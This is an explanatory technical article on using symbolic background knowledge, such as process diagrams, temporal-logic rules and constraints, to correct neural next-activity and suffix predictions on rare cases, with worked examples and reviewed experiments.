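# Using symbolic background knowledge to correct neural predictions on rare cases

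## Neural sequence predictors, rare cases and written rules

A sequence predictor is a neural network that takes the beginning of a sequence and gives a probability to each item that could come next. Businesses and hospitals use such networks to forecast how a loan application or a patient's treatment will continue, which is called predictive process monitoring. The network learns from records of past cases, so its forecasts tend to be good where records are plentiful and poor where they are scarce. The people who run the process often also have background knowledge, which is information beyond the training examples, such as a diagram of the permitted steps, a regulation, a medical classification or a law of physics. Combining this knowledge with a network's predictions can correct errors on rare cases, but it can also introduce errors on common cases that the network had predicted correctly.

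### A small repair process

In a hypothetical appliance repair workshop, most jobs follow the sequence Register, Inspect, Service, Test, Return. In a few, the technician finds an unexpected fault, and the sequence becomes Register, Inspect, Unexpected, Repairing, Test, Return. Donadello, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-Driven Modulation of Neural Networks with Attention Mechanism for Next Activity Prediction*, built an artificial dataset around the same two special activities, Unexpected and Repairing. Of its 1,000 training sequences, 800 were normal and 200 included this pair. The workshop example uses the same proportions.

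Each recorded job is a trace, and a collection of traces is an event log. A trace consists of events, each with an activity name, a case number and a timestamp, and sometimes extras such as the employee or the cost. A trace's variant is its sequence of activity names, so the workshop's log has 1,000 traces but only two variants. *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process* (Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues, 2025) reports that, typically, around 80% of traces in a real log follow a few variants and the other 20% are spread over many. A rare case is an input whose variant or class has few or no training examples, and a common case is one whose variant or class is frequent.

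At any point in a running job, the activities already recorded are the prefix and those still to come are the suffix. After the prefix Register, Inspect, a network trained on the workshop's log should give probabilities of about 0.8 to Service and 0.2 to Unexpected, because those are the frequencies in the data. To predict a whole suffix, the software picks a next activity, appends it to the prefix, runs the network again, and repeats this until the network produces a special end symbol. The probability of the suffix is the product of the probabilities at each step.

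The simplest way to pick the next activity is greedy selection, which always takes the most probable one. On the workshop's log, it picks Service after every inspection and never picks Unexpected. Greedy selection can even miss the most probable suffix. Suppose that for one old washing machine the network gives Service a probability of 0.6 and Unexpected 0.4. Jobs on this washing machine model split evenly between Test and Order part after Service, while Repairing follows Unexpected with probability 0.95. After two steps, the greedy path has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the path through Unexpected has a probability of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.

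Beam search finds the better path by keeping several candidates. At each step it extends every candidate with its likeliest next activities, multiplies in their probabilities, ranks all the extensions and keeps the best few. With a beam of two, both Service and Unexpected survive the first step, and Unexpected–Repairing leads after the second. Donadello and colleagues used a beam of three. Beam search can still miss rare continuations, because they usually begin with an improbable step and a candidate that is dropped early never returns. Many methods for adding background knowledge change the ranking by multiplying in a score for how well each candidate follows the rules.

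The network inside the loop is usually either an LSTM, which passes a running memory along the sequence, or a transformer, which relates all positions in the sequence to one another. The newest kind trains on many logs at once. *Foundation Models for Event Prediction Across Heterogeneous Event Logs* (2026) presents a predictor pretrained on 696 datasets and tested on 50 others. On average it did substantially better than the same architecture trained on a single log. It was deliberately designed not to attach fixed meanings to event labels, so it carries over patterns in how events follow one another, while the meaning of a label such as "Repairing" in a particular workshop still has to come from that workshop.

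### The public logs

Most experiments reuse a few public logs, many of them from the Business Process Intelligence Challenge (BPIC). *Universal Multi-Modal Traceformer* (2026), on a predictor that also uses context data, takes eight of its 13 test logs from BPIC. *RLHGNN* (2025), on a graph-based predictor, gives the case and activity counts for the BPIC logs below.

- Sepsis follows patients with sepsis through a hospital. It has 16 activities and very little repetition: the training set that Mezini, Umili and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring*, drew from it had 547 traces and 438 variants.
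- Helpdesk records support tickets at a software company, and its traces repeat heavily.
- BPIC 2012 records loan applications at a bank, with 13,087 cases and 23 activities.
- BPIC 2013 records the handling of IT faults, in an incidents log (7,554 cases) and a smaller closed-problems log (1,487 cases).
- BPIC 2020 records travel permits and travel expenses in several separate logs; the one for prepaid travel costs has 2,099 cases and 29 activities.

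Research groups filter these logs differently, so the same name can refer to rather different data. In *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction*, for example, Weytjens and Weber (2026) had 9,487 cases left from BPIC 2012 after preprocessing.

### What average accuracy hides

On the workshop's own 1,000 traces, the greedy network makes a total of 5,200 predictions after the first activity of each job, counting the end symbol. It gets 5,000 of them right, an accuracy of 96%, but misses the start of all 200 exceptions.

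A second measure, macro-F1, shows some of this. For a single activity, F1 combines the share of predictions of that activity that were right with the share of its occurrences that the network caught. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all activities with equal weight. In the workshop, Unexpected scores 0, Service falls to 0.89, and the average is 0.84. Weytjens and Weber found the same gap in real data from BPIC 2019, where their models reached high accuracy but very low macro-F1 because they had learned the dominant activities and not the rare ones.

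Weytjens and Weber also ran a baseline that most earlier papers had left out, a table that predicts the most frequent successor based only on the current activity. On most of their seven logs, it came close to fine-tuned language models with up to four billion parameters. The learned models improved on it meaningfully only on BPIC 2012 and BPIC 2017, where they gained more in macro-F1 than in accuracy. So the networks do learn something about less frequent activities, but accuracy is a poor measure of it. Macro-F1 can also miss errors on rare cases, because it weights activities and not the orders in which they occur. For example, a job that goes from Service straight to Return, skipping Test, contains only common activities, so predicting it wrongly would barely change the score.

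The usual way of dividing a log into training and test data adds to the problem, because models are tested mostly on prefixes that also occur in the training data. Researchers typically put a random 80% of traces into training and test on the other 20%. In *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) counted how many test prefixes had already occurred in training with the same activities in the same order. The share exceeded 80% in all five public logs and was close to 100% in Helpdesk and MobIS. Splitting by date instead of at random did not bring it below 80%.

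To show how little such a test requires, Abb and colleagues built a predictor with almost no capacity to generalise. If a prefix appears in the training data, the predictor returns its most frequent continuation there. Otherwise, it returns the most frequent successor of the last activity. It matched a state-of-the-art network on Helpdesk and MobIS and came within a few percentage points on the other logs. They also calculated an upper limit on accuracy, which exists because identical prefixes often continue in different ways and a predictor that gives one answer per prefix must get the less frequent continuations wrong. Pfeiffer and colleagues later estimated that the highest accuracy attainable on Helpdesk from activity order alone is below 80%.

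In the workshop, that ceiling is 96%. The greedy network already reaches it, so it cannot improve on accuracy, the measure the field uses most. A rule that changed the prediction after every inspection from Service to Unexpected would get all 200 exceptions right, but it would also get 800 normal jobs wrong and lower accuracy to 85%.

None of this proves that networks fail on new cases. Abb and colleagues showed that the standard test cannot determine whether they do. Pfeiffer and colleagues, from the same group, then ran tests that could. They simulated logs in which no test prefix occurred in training. They also split BPIC 2012 and BPIC 2017 in half by date and removed from the later half every prefix that appeared in the earlier half. The results differ considerably with the kind of novelty.

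### Four kinds of rare case

"Rare" can describe several separate problems, and knowledge that solves one can be useless for another. Writers on this subject often treat them as one. Donadello and colleagues, for example, motivate their method with a surgery room that is suddenly out of use and with processes that change over time, but test it on variants with few training examples.

One kind of rare case is a variant with few examples. If 20 of the workshop's 1,000 jobs had taken the detour, the network would give Unexpected a probability of about 0.02 after an inspection, which is correct as a frequency. But it would have no reason to expect the detour in the job at hand. Background knowledge would have to supply a condition that separates this job from the others, such as "machines with a corroded pump need an unplanned repair". Twenty examples may also be too few for the network to learn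 reliably what comes after Unexpected, and a process diagram can supply that.

A variant with no examples at all need not be a difficulty. Abb and colleagues give the case of three steps that can happen in any order and always lead to the same fourth. If the log contains five of the six possible orders, a decent predictor should cope with the sixth. In simulations of this kind, both networks that Pfeiffer and colleagues tested predicted the step after the block with 100% accuracy. On the real logs unseen prefixes cost more:

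| Log and network | Accuracy, all test prefixes | Accuracy, unseen prefixes only |
|---|---|---|
| BPIC 2012, LSTM (activities only) | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| BPIC 2012, network with context data | 83.1% | 72.2% |
| BPIC 2017, LSTM (activities only) | 87.2% | 81.2% |
| BPIC 2017, network with context data | 91.2% | 82.7% |

Performance dropped most on activities that had never appeared in training. In the harder of two simulations, the LSTM fell from 89% to 75%, and the context-using network fell from nearly 100% to 56%. To help in these cases, background knowledge would have to specify where the new activity belongs and what follows it. When familiar activities appear in a new order, background knowledge may be redundant, because the network may well have learned the structure already.

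The closed surgery room is a different problem because the fact that decides what happens next is missing from the inputs. The patient's prefix looks as it would on any other day. A larger network or more data of the same sort would not help. A general diagram of the hospital's procedures would not help much either, since it permits both the operation and the delay. Somebody has to supply the fact that there will be no operations before Thursday. *An Eye into the Future* (Di Francescomarino, Ghidini and colleagues, 2017) starts from this situation, in which people have information about how a running case will develop that past executions do not contain.

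Drift is a change over time in the process that produces the data. Abb and colleagues illustrate it with a three-trace log in which activity C comes after B throughout 2022, and D comes after B in 2023. Under drift, the network has plenty of examples, but they are out of date. Background knowledge must supply the new procedure and its start date, at least until enough new traces accumulate for retraining. Rules also go out of date. *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data* (Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of methods that join neural networks to explicit knowledge, notes that many such systems assume their rules hold everywhere, and lists detecting when to revise a rule as an open problem. Pfeiffer and colleagues did not test drift.

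### Forms of written knowledge

A Petri net is a process diagram made of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which stand for activities. A transition can fire when every place leading into it holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and puts one into each place the transition leads to. In the workshop's net, Inspect puts a token into a place that leads to both Service and Unexpected, and only one of them can use it. If Unexpected fires, it puts a token into a place that leads only to Repairing. Service and Repairing both put a token into the place before Test. A transition that leads to two places creates two tokens, which is how a net represents parallel work.

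Replaying a trace on the net yields a compliance score, a number from 0 to 1 for how well a sequence fits the background knowledge. Take a job that runs Register, Inspect, Unexpected, Test, Return. Test needs a token that is not there, so the replay adds one and counts it as missing; the token waiting for Repairing stays behind and counts as remaining. The usual formula is

½ (1 − missing / consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining / produced).

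This job produces six tokens, one at the start and one from each activity, and consumes six, including the one taken out at the end. Its score is ½ × 5/6 + ½ × 5/6, or 0.83.

Temporal rules constrain only the order of activities. The reports on process prediction mostly use LTLf, a logic for finite sequences, to express them. For example, the rule that every Unexpected must eventually be followed by a Repairing is written G(Unexpected → F Repairing), where G means "at every point" and F means "now or at some later point". A computer checks this rule with an automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the trace. The automaton starts in a state where no repair is due. Unexpected moves it to a state where a repair is due, Repairing moves it back, and other activities change nothing. Mezini and colleagues add an end-of-trace symbol, which sends the automaton to a final success state if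 no repair is due and to a failure state otherwise.

Until a trace ends, it can still satisfy the repair rule, because Repairing may yet occur. A prohibition such as "Unexpected never occurs" is permanently violated as soon as Unexpected appears. A prohibition can therefore guide predictions at every step, whereas the repair rule only prevents the trace from ending too soon. The repair rule is also looser than the Petri net, because it accepts the sequence Unexpected, Test, Repairing, Return, on which the net would get stuck.

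If-then rules are the most familiar form of symbolic background knowledge. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) gives an example from image recognition: if something is a shark, it is a fish, and if it is a shark, it is not a trout. Rules like these keep a network's outputs consistent with one another. A rule can also mention the input, as in "if the pump is corroded, the next step is Unexpected". Such a rule can single out the exceptional case if someone recorded the state of the pump.

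A classification tree groups classes under broader ones, such as shark and trout under fish. Each branch amounts to an if-then rule, but the tree also shows which classes are closely related. In a medical classification, a rare kind of pneumonia sits under pneumonia, so a network with a handful of examples of the rare kind can draw on thousands of examples of related kinds. Physical laws are another form of background knowledge, usually equations that a forecast must obey, such as the conservation of mass.

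Any of these can act as a hard constraint, which excludes outputs that violate it, or as a soft constraint, which makes them less likely. Oneto and colleagues observe that practitioners often choose soft rules to allow for noise and exceptions. The rule weight sets how strongly the knowledge counts relative to the network or the data.

### Where the knowledge enters

An engineer can add background knowledge to the network's input by attaching to each case what the knowledge implies about it, such as the broader disease group of a diagnosis or the current state of an automaton. The network learns from the training data how much to use this information, so if the data contain few rare cases, it may learn not to use it.

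Rules can also enter through the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. This loss ordinarily measures how little probability the network gave to the true next item, and the designer adds a penalty for breaking rules. Oneto and colleagues give a general form, the ordinary loss plus a weight times the violations. Mezini and colleagues use α times the data loss plus (1 − α) times the rule loss. The rules affect the network only during training, so they add no computation at prediction time. However, nothing guarantees that a given prediction obeys them, and changing a rule means training the network again.

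The knowledge can also be applied during decoding, the stage that turns probabilities into a predicted sequence. The software either checks finished suffixes against the rules or uses the rules to rank candidates during beam search. Because this leaves the network unchanged, its operators can replace a rule the day a surgery room closes. However, decoding can only choose among the candidates that reach it. Giunchiglia and colleagues also describe output layers that force every prediction to satisfy the rules. These layers act at the same stage, but the network can be trained with them in place.

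### Suffix similarity and satisfaction rate

Most of the process experiments score a predicted suffix by its edit distance from the true one. The Damerau-Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of adjacent elements that turns one sequence into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence normalises it, and suffix similarity is one minus the result.

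Suppose the true suffix after Inspect is Unexpected, Repairing, Test, Return, and the network predicts Service, Test, Return. Correcting the prediction takes two edits, replacing Service with Unexpected and inserting Repairing, so the similarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. All of that similarity comes from Test, Return, the ending that both variants share. If the network had predicted Unexpected, Repairing, Return, Test, a single swap would have corrected it, and the similarity would have been 0.75. One mistake changes the score more when the suffix is short. Donadello and colleagues point out that when only one activity is left to predict, a single mistake reduces the score to zero.

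Satisfaction rate is the share of predicted sequences that obey the given rules, whether or not they are correct. For example, suppose a network predicts Service, Test, Return for every job. Its satisfaction rate is 100% on the rule that Repairing must come after Unexpected, because it never predicts Unexpected, but its predictions are wrong for all 200 exceptional jobs.

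## What theory says: when rules can overturn a prediction and what they cost

When a network prefers one continuation and the rules favour another, the software needs a way to choose. Donadello and colleagues give every candidate in their beam search a combined score,

p^(1−w) × C^w,

where p is the network's probability, C is the compliance score and w is the rule weight, a number between 0 and 1. At w = 0 only the network counts, and at w = 1 only the rules count.

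### The weight needed to overturn a prediction

Call the common continuation c and the rare one r, and suppose that r fits the rules better. Then r wins if p_r^(1−w) × C_r^w is larger than p_c^(1−w) × C_c^w. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns this into

w / (1 − w) > ln(p_c / p_r) / ln(C_r / C_c).

The numerator on the right measures how strongly the network favours the common continuation, and the denominator measures how strongly the rules favour the rare one. For example, suppose r complies fully (C_r = 1) and C_c = 0.6. If the network gives c a probability of 0.9 and r a probability of 0.1, the right-hand side is 2.20 / 0.51 = 4.3, and w must exceed about 0.81. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the right-hand side is 13.5 and w must exceed about 0.93. As p_r approaches zero, the required weight approaches 1. Donadello and colleagues, who use the score in a beam search experiment,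 also note that compliance cannot make up for a network probability close to zero.

The same inequality gives the longest odds that a chosen weight can overturn, again with C_r = 1:

| Rule weight w | Odds it can overturn if C_c = 0.6 | Odds it can overturn if C_c = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 7.7 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 99 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 |
| 0.95 | about 16,000 to 1 | 32 to 1 |

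The value 0.83 is the token-replay score of the workshop job that skipped its repair. Even a clear violation can lower a trace's compliance score only slightly, and a weight of 0.9 would then not overturn odds of 9 to 1. A rule weight is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the rules unless one also knows how the software computes compliance. High weights are also hard to tune, because raising the weight from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies the odds in the middle column by more than 160.

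These figures apply to a single step. Over several steps, the formula multiplies by the compliance of the lengthened trace each time, so an early violation counts again at every later step. Suppose c and r each begin a continuation whose later activities are predicted with near certainty, and their compliance scores stay at 0.6 and 1. The required weight then falls from 0.81 to about 0.52 after four steps, but the rare candidate benefits only if it is still in the beam by then. The effect is weaker with token replay, because one missing token is a smaller share of a longer trace and C_c rises back towards 1.

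### When the same weight spoils a correct prediction

The inequality does not depend on which continuation is correct. In the workshop, the network gives Service 0.8 and Unexpected 0.2 after every inspection. Suppose somebody drew the process diagram for faulty machines only and left Service out, so that Service has a compliance score of 0.6 and Unexpected has a score of 1. Any weight above 0.73 then changes every prediction to Unexpected, which is wrong for the 800 normal jobs, and any weight below 0.73 changes nothing. No weight gets both the normal and the faulty jobs right, because every job has the same prefix at that point and therefore the same probabilities and compliance scores.

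A complete and accurate diagram permits both Service and Unexpected, so both score 1, the fraction's denominator is zero, and no weight changes the ranking. The diagram can still help later in the trace, for example by ruling out a Test straight after Unexpected. But identifying the exceptional jobs at inspection requires a rule about the individual job, such as the one about corroded pumps.

Even such a rule need not be right every time to improve accuracy. Suppose 100 machines have corroded pumps, and 60 of them need the unplanned repair. Overturning the network's prediction for all 100 corrects 60 predictions and makes 40 correct ones wrong. Rules improve accuracy if, and only if, they are right more often than the network on the cases where they overturn its prediction.

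The danger is greatest for common predictions that the network makes correctly but without much confidence. If only 2% of jobs took the detour, the odds against it would be 49 to 1, and a rule with the same compliance scores would need a weight of 0.88 to overturn them. That weight would also overturn every prediction with shorter odds wherever the rules wrongly gave the common continuation a score of 0.6. With a weight high enough to correct very rare cases, errors in the rules can therefore easily overturn correct predictions.

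### What a gain on rare cases may cost

Suppose a share q of all inputs is rare, and the rules raise accuracy by g on rare cases and lower it by l on common ones. Overall accuracy then changes by

q × g − (1 − q) × l.

If rare cases are 5% of inputs, a loss of about 0.005 in accuracy on common cases cancels a gain of 0.10 on rare ones. In 10,000 predictions, the rules would produce no overall gain if they corrected 50 of the 500 rare cases but spoiled 50 of the 9,500 common ones. If rare cases were 1% of inputs, a loss of about 0.001 would cancel the same gain.

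Losses this small are hard to detect. An accuracy of 85% measured on 5,000 common cases has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, which is as large as the loss itself. Comparing the two methods case by case can detect smaller losses, but only if the test set includes common cases.

Overall accuracy may also be the wrong measure. If an error on a rare case does ten times as much harm as an error on a common one, as it might in a hospital, the loss that would cancel the gain rises from 0.005 to about 0.05. This calculation requires someone to decide how much worse one error is than the other.

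### Rules that are sometimes wrong

*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) proves when an imperfect rule improves predictions on average. In the paper's setting, a network picks one label for each input, and a rule specifies which labels that input may have. The violation rate V is the average probability the network gives to forbidden labels. The noise rate N is the share of inputs whose true label the rule forbids.

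At prediction time, the software subtracts a penalty μ from the score of each forbidden label, which multiplies the label's probability by e^−μ, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. An infinite μ is a hard constraint. A finite μ can overturn odds of up to e^μ to 1, so it corresponds to w / (1 − w) times ln(1 / C) in the combined score.

The measure of success is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the true label. Wang and colleagues proved that some positive penalty lowers cross-entropy if and only if V is greater than N, meaning that the network breaks the rule more often than the true labels do.

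A small increase in μ lowers the log-probability of the true label on the share N of inputs where the rule is wrong. The rescaling raises the log-probability of every label, in proportion to the probability still on forbidden labels. The net gain per unit of μ is therefore the current violation rate minus N. This gain starts out positive only if V is greater than N, and it reaches zero once the penalty has lowered the network's violation rate to N.

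Suppose a network gives forbidden steps a probability of 10% on every input, but they occur 2% of the time. The best penalty is then about 1.7, and by Wang and colleagues' formula, any penalty up to about 5 does not increase the average cross-entropy. A hard constraint would make the cross-entropy infinite, because it would give zero probability to the true label in 2% of cases.

However, a penalty of 1.7 can only overturn odds of up to 5.4 to 1, so it would not correct a mistaken prediction of 0.9 against 0.1, which has odds of 9 to 1. The penalty that gives the best probabilities on average can therefore be too weak to correct the confident errors that rare cases tend to produce.

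The theorem also explains why rules may not help a well-trained network much. If the network's probabilities match the true frequencies, it breaks any rule about the prefix exactly as often as real cases do, so V equals N and no penalty helps. The workshop network's probabilities match in this way after an inspection. A rule about corroded pumps can still help because it uses a fact that the network lacks.

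V and N are averages over all inputs, which seriously limits their use for studying rare cases. However, the same reasoning applies within any group of inputs, so one can check rare and common cases separately. Suppose 5% of inputs are rare, and on these the network gives forbidden labels a probability of 50% although they never occur. On common cases, it gives forbidden labels a probability of 1%, but they occur 3% of the time. Overall, V is 3.5% and N is 2.9%, so some penalty improves the average, yet every positive penalty makes predictions on common cases worse. If forbidden labels occurred in 4% of common cases, N would exceed V and no penalty would improve the average, even though a penalty could greatly improve predictions on rare cases.

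Wang and colleagues assume that each input has exactly one correct label. Process logs violate this assumption because identical prefixes often continue in different ways. The argument for the prediction-time result does not depend on it, however. Wang and colleagues also use rules that only permit or forbid a label, whereas token replay measures degrees of compliance. Their work does not cover sequences, where a choice at one step changes which rules apply at the next.

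### Hard rules applied step by step

The usual way to enforce a hard constraint on a sequence is masking. At each step, the software finds the symbols that can still lead to a legal sequence, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. Every finished sequence is legal, but masking distorts the relative probabilities of legal sequences.

Suppose a sequence can start with a or b, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The network then produces a legal ending with probability 0.01 after a and 0.9 after b. Both starts can lead to a legal sequence, so masking doesn't change their probabilities and picks a 90% of the time. But without masking, the probability of producing a legal sequence is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for those that start with a and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for those that start with b. The correct probability of a, given that the sequence is legal, is therefore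 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%. Here, masking usually rejects the rare start, b, although it is the better choice, and forces sequences that start with a into an ending to which the network gives a very low probability.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact correction, which is to multiply the network's probability for each symbol by the probability that the network, continuing freely after that symbol, would end up with a legal sequence. This second factor, called expected future grammaticality, is 0.01 for a and 0.9 for b in the example. Masking replaces it with 1 whenever it is above zero.

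They demonstrated the damage by asking the language model Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. Without constraints, it complied about 90% of the time. They then used masking to impose a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1, and only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to produce 00000.

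Computing the correction exactly is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all legal endings. Park and colleagues approximate it with ASAp, which repeatedly generates sequences and records how much probability leads to dead ends. They proved that its estimates converge to the correct values as the number of samples grows, but the first sample is no better than plain masking.

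To reduce that burden, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small model to estimate the correction from the current state of the grammar checker and the candidate symbol. They fit it once for each grammar, on 1,000 unconstrained outputs labelled as legal or illegal. On 14 grammars for short formulas, it brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. A simple version took 2.5 seconds per sequence, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Results on four database queries were mixed, and plain masking remained best on the only one that joined tables.

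*AdapTrack* (2025) is designed to preserve the original model's probability ratio between any two legal sequences. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and trains the model under it with reinforcement learning, rewarding whole sequences.

Restoring the network's own probabilities removes the damage done by masking but adds no knowledge about rare cases. If the network is wrong about which legal sequence is likely, an exact correction reproduces the error. For beam search, a partial remedy that needs less computation is to delete illegal steps without rescaling the rest, so that every legal sequence keeps its original probability. With one legal ending for each start, the path through b then scores 0.09 and the path through a scores 0.009, and the search returns the path through b if it stays in the beam long enough.

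All of this assumes that the rules accept every valid sequence. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) studied rules that reject some valid sequences. They call a set of rules sound if it accepts only valid outputs and complete if it accepts every valid output. Their main test used an existing checker that blocks code violating the type rules of the programming language TypeScript. The checker is incomplete because, for example, it rejects any call to a function defined later in the program, which TypeScript allows.

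The checker lowered the share of programs that passed their tests in almost every comparison across six language models. With Qwen-2.5-32B at its most predictable setting, the share fell from 82% to 72% on one set of problems. Biagiola and colleagues also examined 4,231 programs that a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, had generated without the checker. All of them compiled, but the checker would have rejected 982.

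In one example, a model was about to call isPalindrome, which it would normally have defined a few lines later. The checker blocked the name after its first letters, so the model completed it as isNaN, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

Biagiola and colleagues then varied the checker's completeness directly, using a simpler language for configuration files. A complete checker raised the share of correct outputs by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. Removing features from the complete checker cut performance by as much as 97%. These results are for code, where researchers can write down nearly all the valid forms. A hospital's process diagram is much less likely to be complete, so hard constraints are probably riskier there.

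### Rules as a training penalty

Wang and colleagues also analysed adding a penalty to the training loss, equal to the rate of rule violations multiplied by a rule weight ρ. The penalty has a drawback, but it excludes networks that often break the rule, which leaves fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. It does not require labels, because software can check for violations on unlabelled inputs.

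The benefit can be small. In one worked example, a linear classifier with ten labels learns from a rule that excludes one label altogether. The rule lowers the theoretical limit on the classifier's capacity to overfit by less than 3%. A rule that excludes more of the plausible networks would lower the limit by more.

The cost is a bias towards networks that obey the rule but predict less well, and it can arise even when the rule is always right. Suppose the rule says that only Service or Unexpected may follow Inspect, and the correct answer for one job is Unexpected. Two candidate networks give these probabilities:

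| Network | Unexpected (correct) | Service (permitted) | Return (forbidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the error is one minus the probability of the correct answer, A has an error of 0.4 and B has an error of 0.5. With ρ = 1, the penalty raises A's total to 0.7 and leaves B's at 0.5, so training selects B, the worse predictor. If the software had instead kept A and removed Return at prediction time, the probability of Unexpected would have risen to 0.6 / 0.7, or 0.86.

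In general, Wang and colleagues showed that the added error is at most ρ times the difference between the most accurate network's violation rate and the lowest violation rate any candidate network can achieve. If the most accurate network also has the lowest violation rate, the added error is zero. That condition is more plausible for a large network and a rule with few exceptions.

The penalty can also push a network away from rare activities, since one that never predicts Unexpected never breaks the workshop's repair rule.

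Using a rule in both training and prediction can be redundant or harmful. A strong training penalty lowers the violation rate, and once that rate is no higher than the noise rate N, a penalty at prediction time cannot help. If some candidate network never breaks the rule, this is certain to happen when the training penalty's weight ρ is at least 1/N, which is 50 for a rule with 2% exceptions and 5 for one with 20%. A milder training penalty can work together with a penalty at prediction time. Wang and colleagues proved that enforcing the rule at both stages can more than make up for the bias, most easily when the rule has no exceptions.

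Fine-tuning experiments by Biagiola and colleagues show a similar bias in practice. They rewarded models for writing programs that the incomplete TypeScript checker accepts, whether or not the programs worked. On one set of problems, this raised Qwen's score with the checker by about five percentage points, to 77%, still below its 82% without the checker. Gemma-2-2B's scores with and without the checker became equal at about 32%, but only because its score without the checker fell by 3.7 points.

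### When the rules create the imbalance

Rare cases are hard to learn because they have few examples. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2024), in *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*, showed that a symbolic component can also make some classes harder to learn than others, even when all classes are equally frequent. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, describes this effect as inherent in such systems.

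In their main example, a network learns to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labeled only with the larger of the two digits. If all ten digits are equally common, zero is the hardest to learn and nine the easiest. Misreading a zero as a one changes the maximum only if the other digit is also zero, so nine pairs out of ten don't reveal the error. Misreading a nine as an eight changes the maximum in nine pairs out of ten.

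The order reverses if the maxima are equally common instead. Both digits must then be zero in a tenth of all pairs, so zeros have to make up about 32% of the digits, while nines make up only 5%. Zero becomes the easiest digit to learn. Which class is learned worst therefore depends on both the data and the rule.

To turn this into a theorem, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth considered every pattern of misreadings that would produce a given rate of wrong maxima, and calculated the highest error rate that any such pattern allows for each digit. These rates are upper bounds, not forecasts, but zero was indeed the hardest digit to learn in their experiment with equally common digits.

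The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that the symbolic function is known and always correct, and that the network learns only from the function's output. A process predictor is usually trained on the true next activity at every step. This gives it direct evidence about each class, so the imbalance should be weaker. The theorem does not cover training that combines direct labels with rules, or rules that are sometimes wrong.

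Wang, Tsamoura and Roth also tested ways to reduce the imbalance. They estimated how frequent each hidden class was and steered the network towards those frequencies, either during training or by adjusting its outputs afterwards. In one task, the network learned to classify photographs from only the closest shared category of each pair. When the classes were equally common, steering during training raised accuracy from 70% to 80%. Adjusting the outputs as well lowered the average to 69%, with large differences between the three runs. When some classes were more common than others and their frequencies were estimated more crudely, the same adjustment raised accuracy from 68% to 77%.

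## Decoding experiments with process models taken from the test cases

The method in *An Eye into the Future* leaves the network unchanged and applies temporal rules only to finished suffixes. An LSTM trained on past cases predicts the three most likely next activities for each candidate, and a beam search keeps the best candidates. When a candidate reaches the end symbol, the software checks the whole trace against the rules. It discards traces that fail and returns the first one that passes. Short candidates finish first, so the result is not always the most probable trace that obeys the rules.

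Di Francescomarino and colleagues chose this approach because the knowledge may concern a single case. If a patient is allergic to a treatment, the rule "this treatment never occurs" holds only for that patient, and retraining the network for every patient would be impractical.

### Rules mined from a tenth of the test traces

The researchers tested the method on six logs, which ranged from 911 hospital traces with 424 different activities (BPIC 2011) to 31,508 loan applications with 26 (BPIC 2017). They trained on 67% of each log and used the other 33% as the test set. A mining program extracted rules that held in every trace of a random 10% sample of the test set. The researchers then combined one to three of these rules at random, which kept them from hand-picking favourable ones. A weak rule required some activity A to occur. A strong rule also required every A to be followed by some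 activity B. They chose the number of rules so that about half of the test set would satisfy them, and tested only on those traces.

They also corrected for loops. The network tended to repeat the same few activities, so the software lowered the probability of starting a cycle again, more sharply with each repetition. The table gives suffix similarity on the traces that satisfied the strong rules.

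| Log | Network alone | With loop correction | With loop correction and strong rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.831 |
| BPIC 2013 | 0.116 | 0.502 | 0.596 |
| BPIC 2017 | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.510 |
| BPIC 2012 | 0.071 | 0.387 | 0.416 |
| BPIC 2011 | 0.204 | 0.281 | 0.274 |
| Environmental permits | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.070 |

The loop correction accounts for most of the improvement on BPIC 2012 and BPIC 2013. On BPIC 2013, the uncorrected network predicted about 100 activities on average, compared with a true average of about 7. The strong rules then added 0.094 on BPIC 2013 and 0.029 on BPIC 2012, and the weak rules added only 0.001 on BPIC 2012.

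On Helpdesk, the whole gain of 0.280 came from the rules. The network had been ending its predictions too early, after 1.4 activities on average instead of 3. Even the weak rule, which only required one particular activity to occur, raised similarity to 0.747. It probably helped by rejecting suffixes that ended before that activity.

On the environmental permits log, the rules made predictions much worse. The paper attributes this to the large number of activities relative to the number of traces. The damage seems to arise during the search. The strong rules required four particular activities out of 381, and the software rejected every finished suffix that lacked one of them, so the search continued and the suffixes grew. Predictions averaged 95 activities, while the true average was 29.

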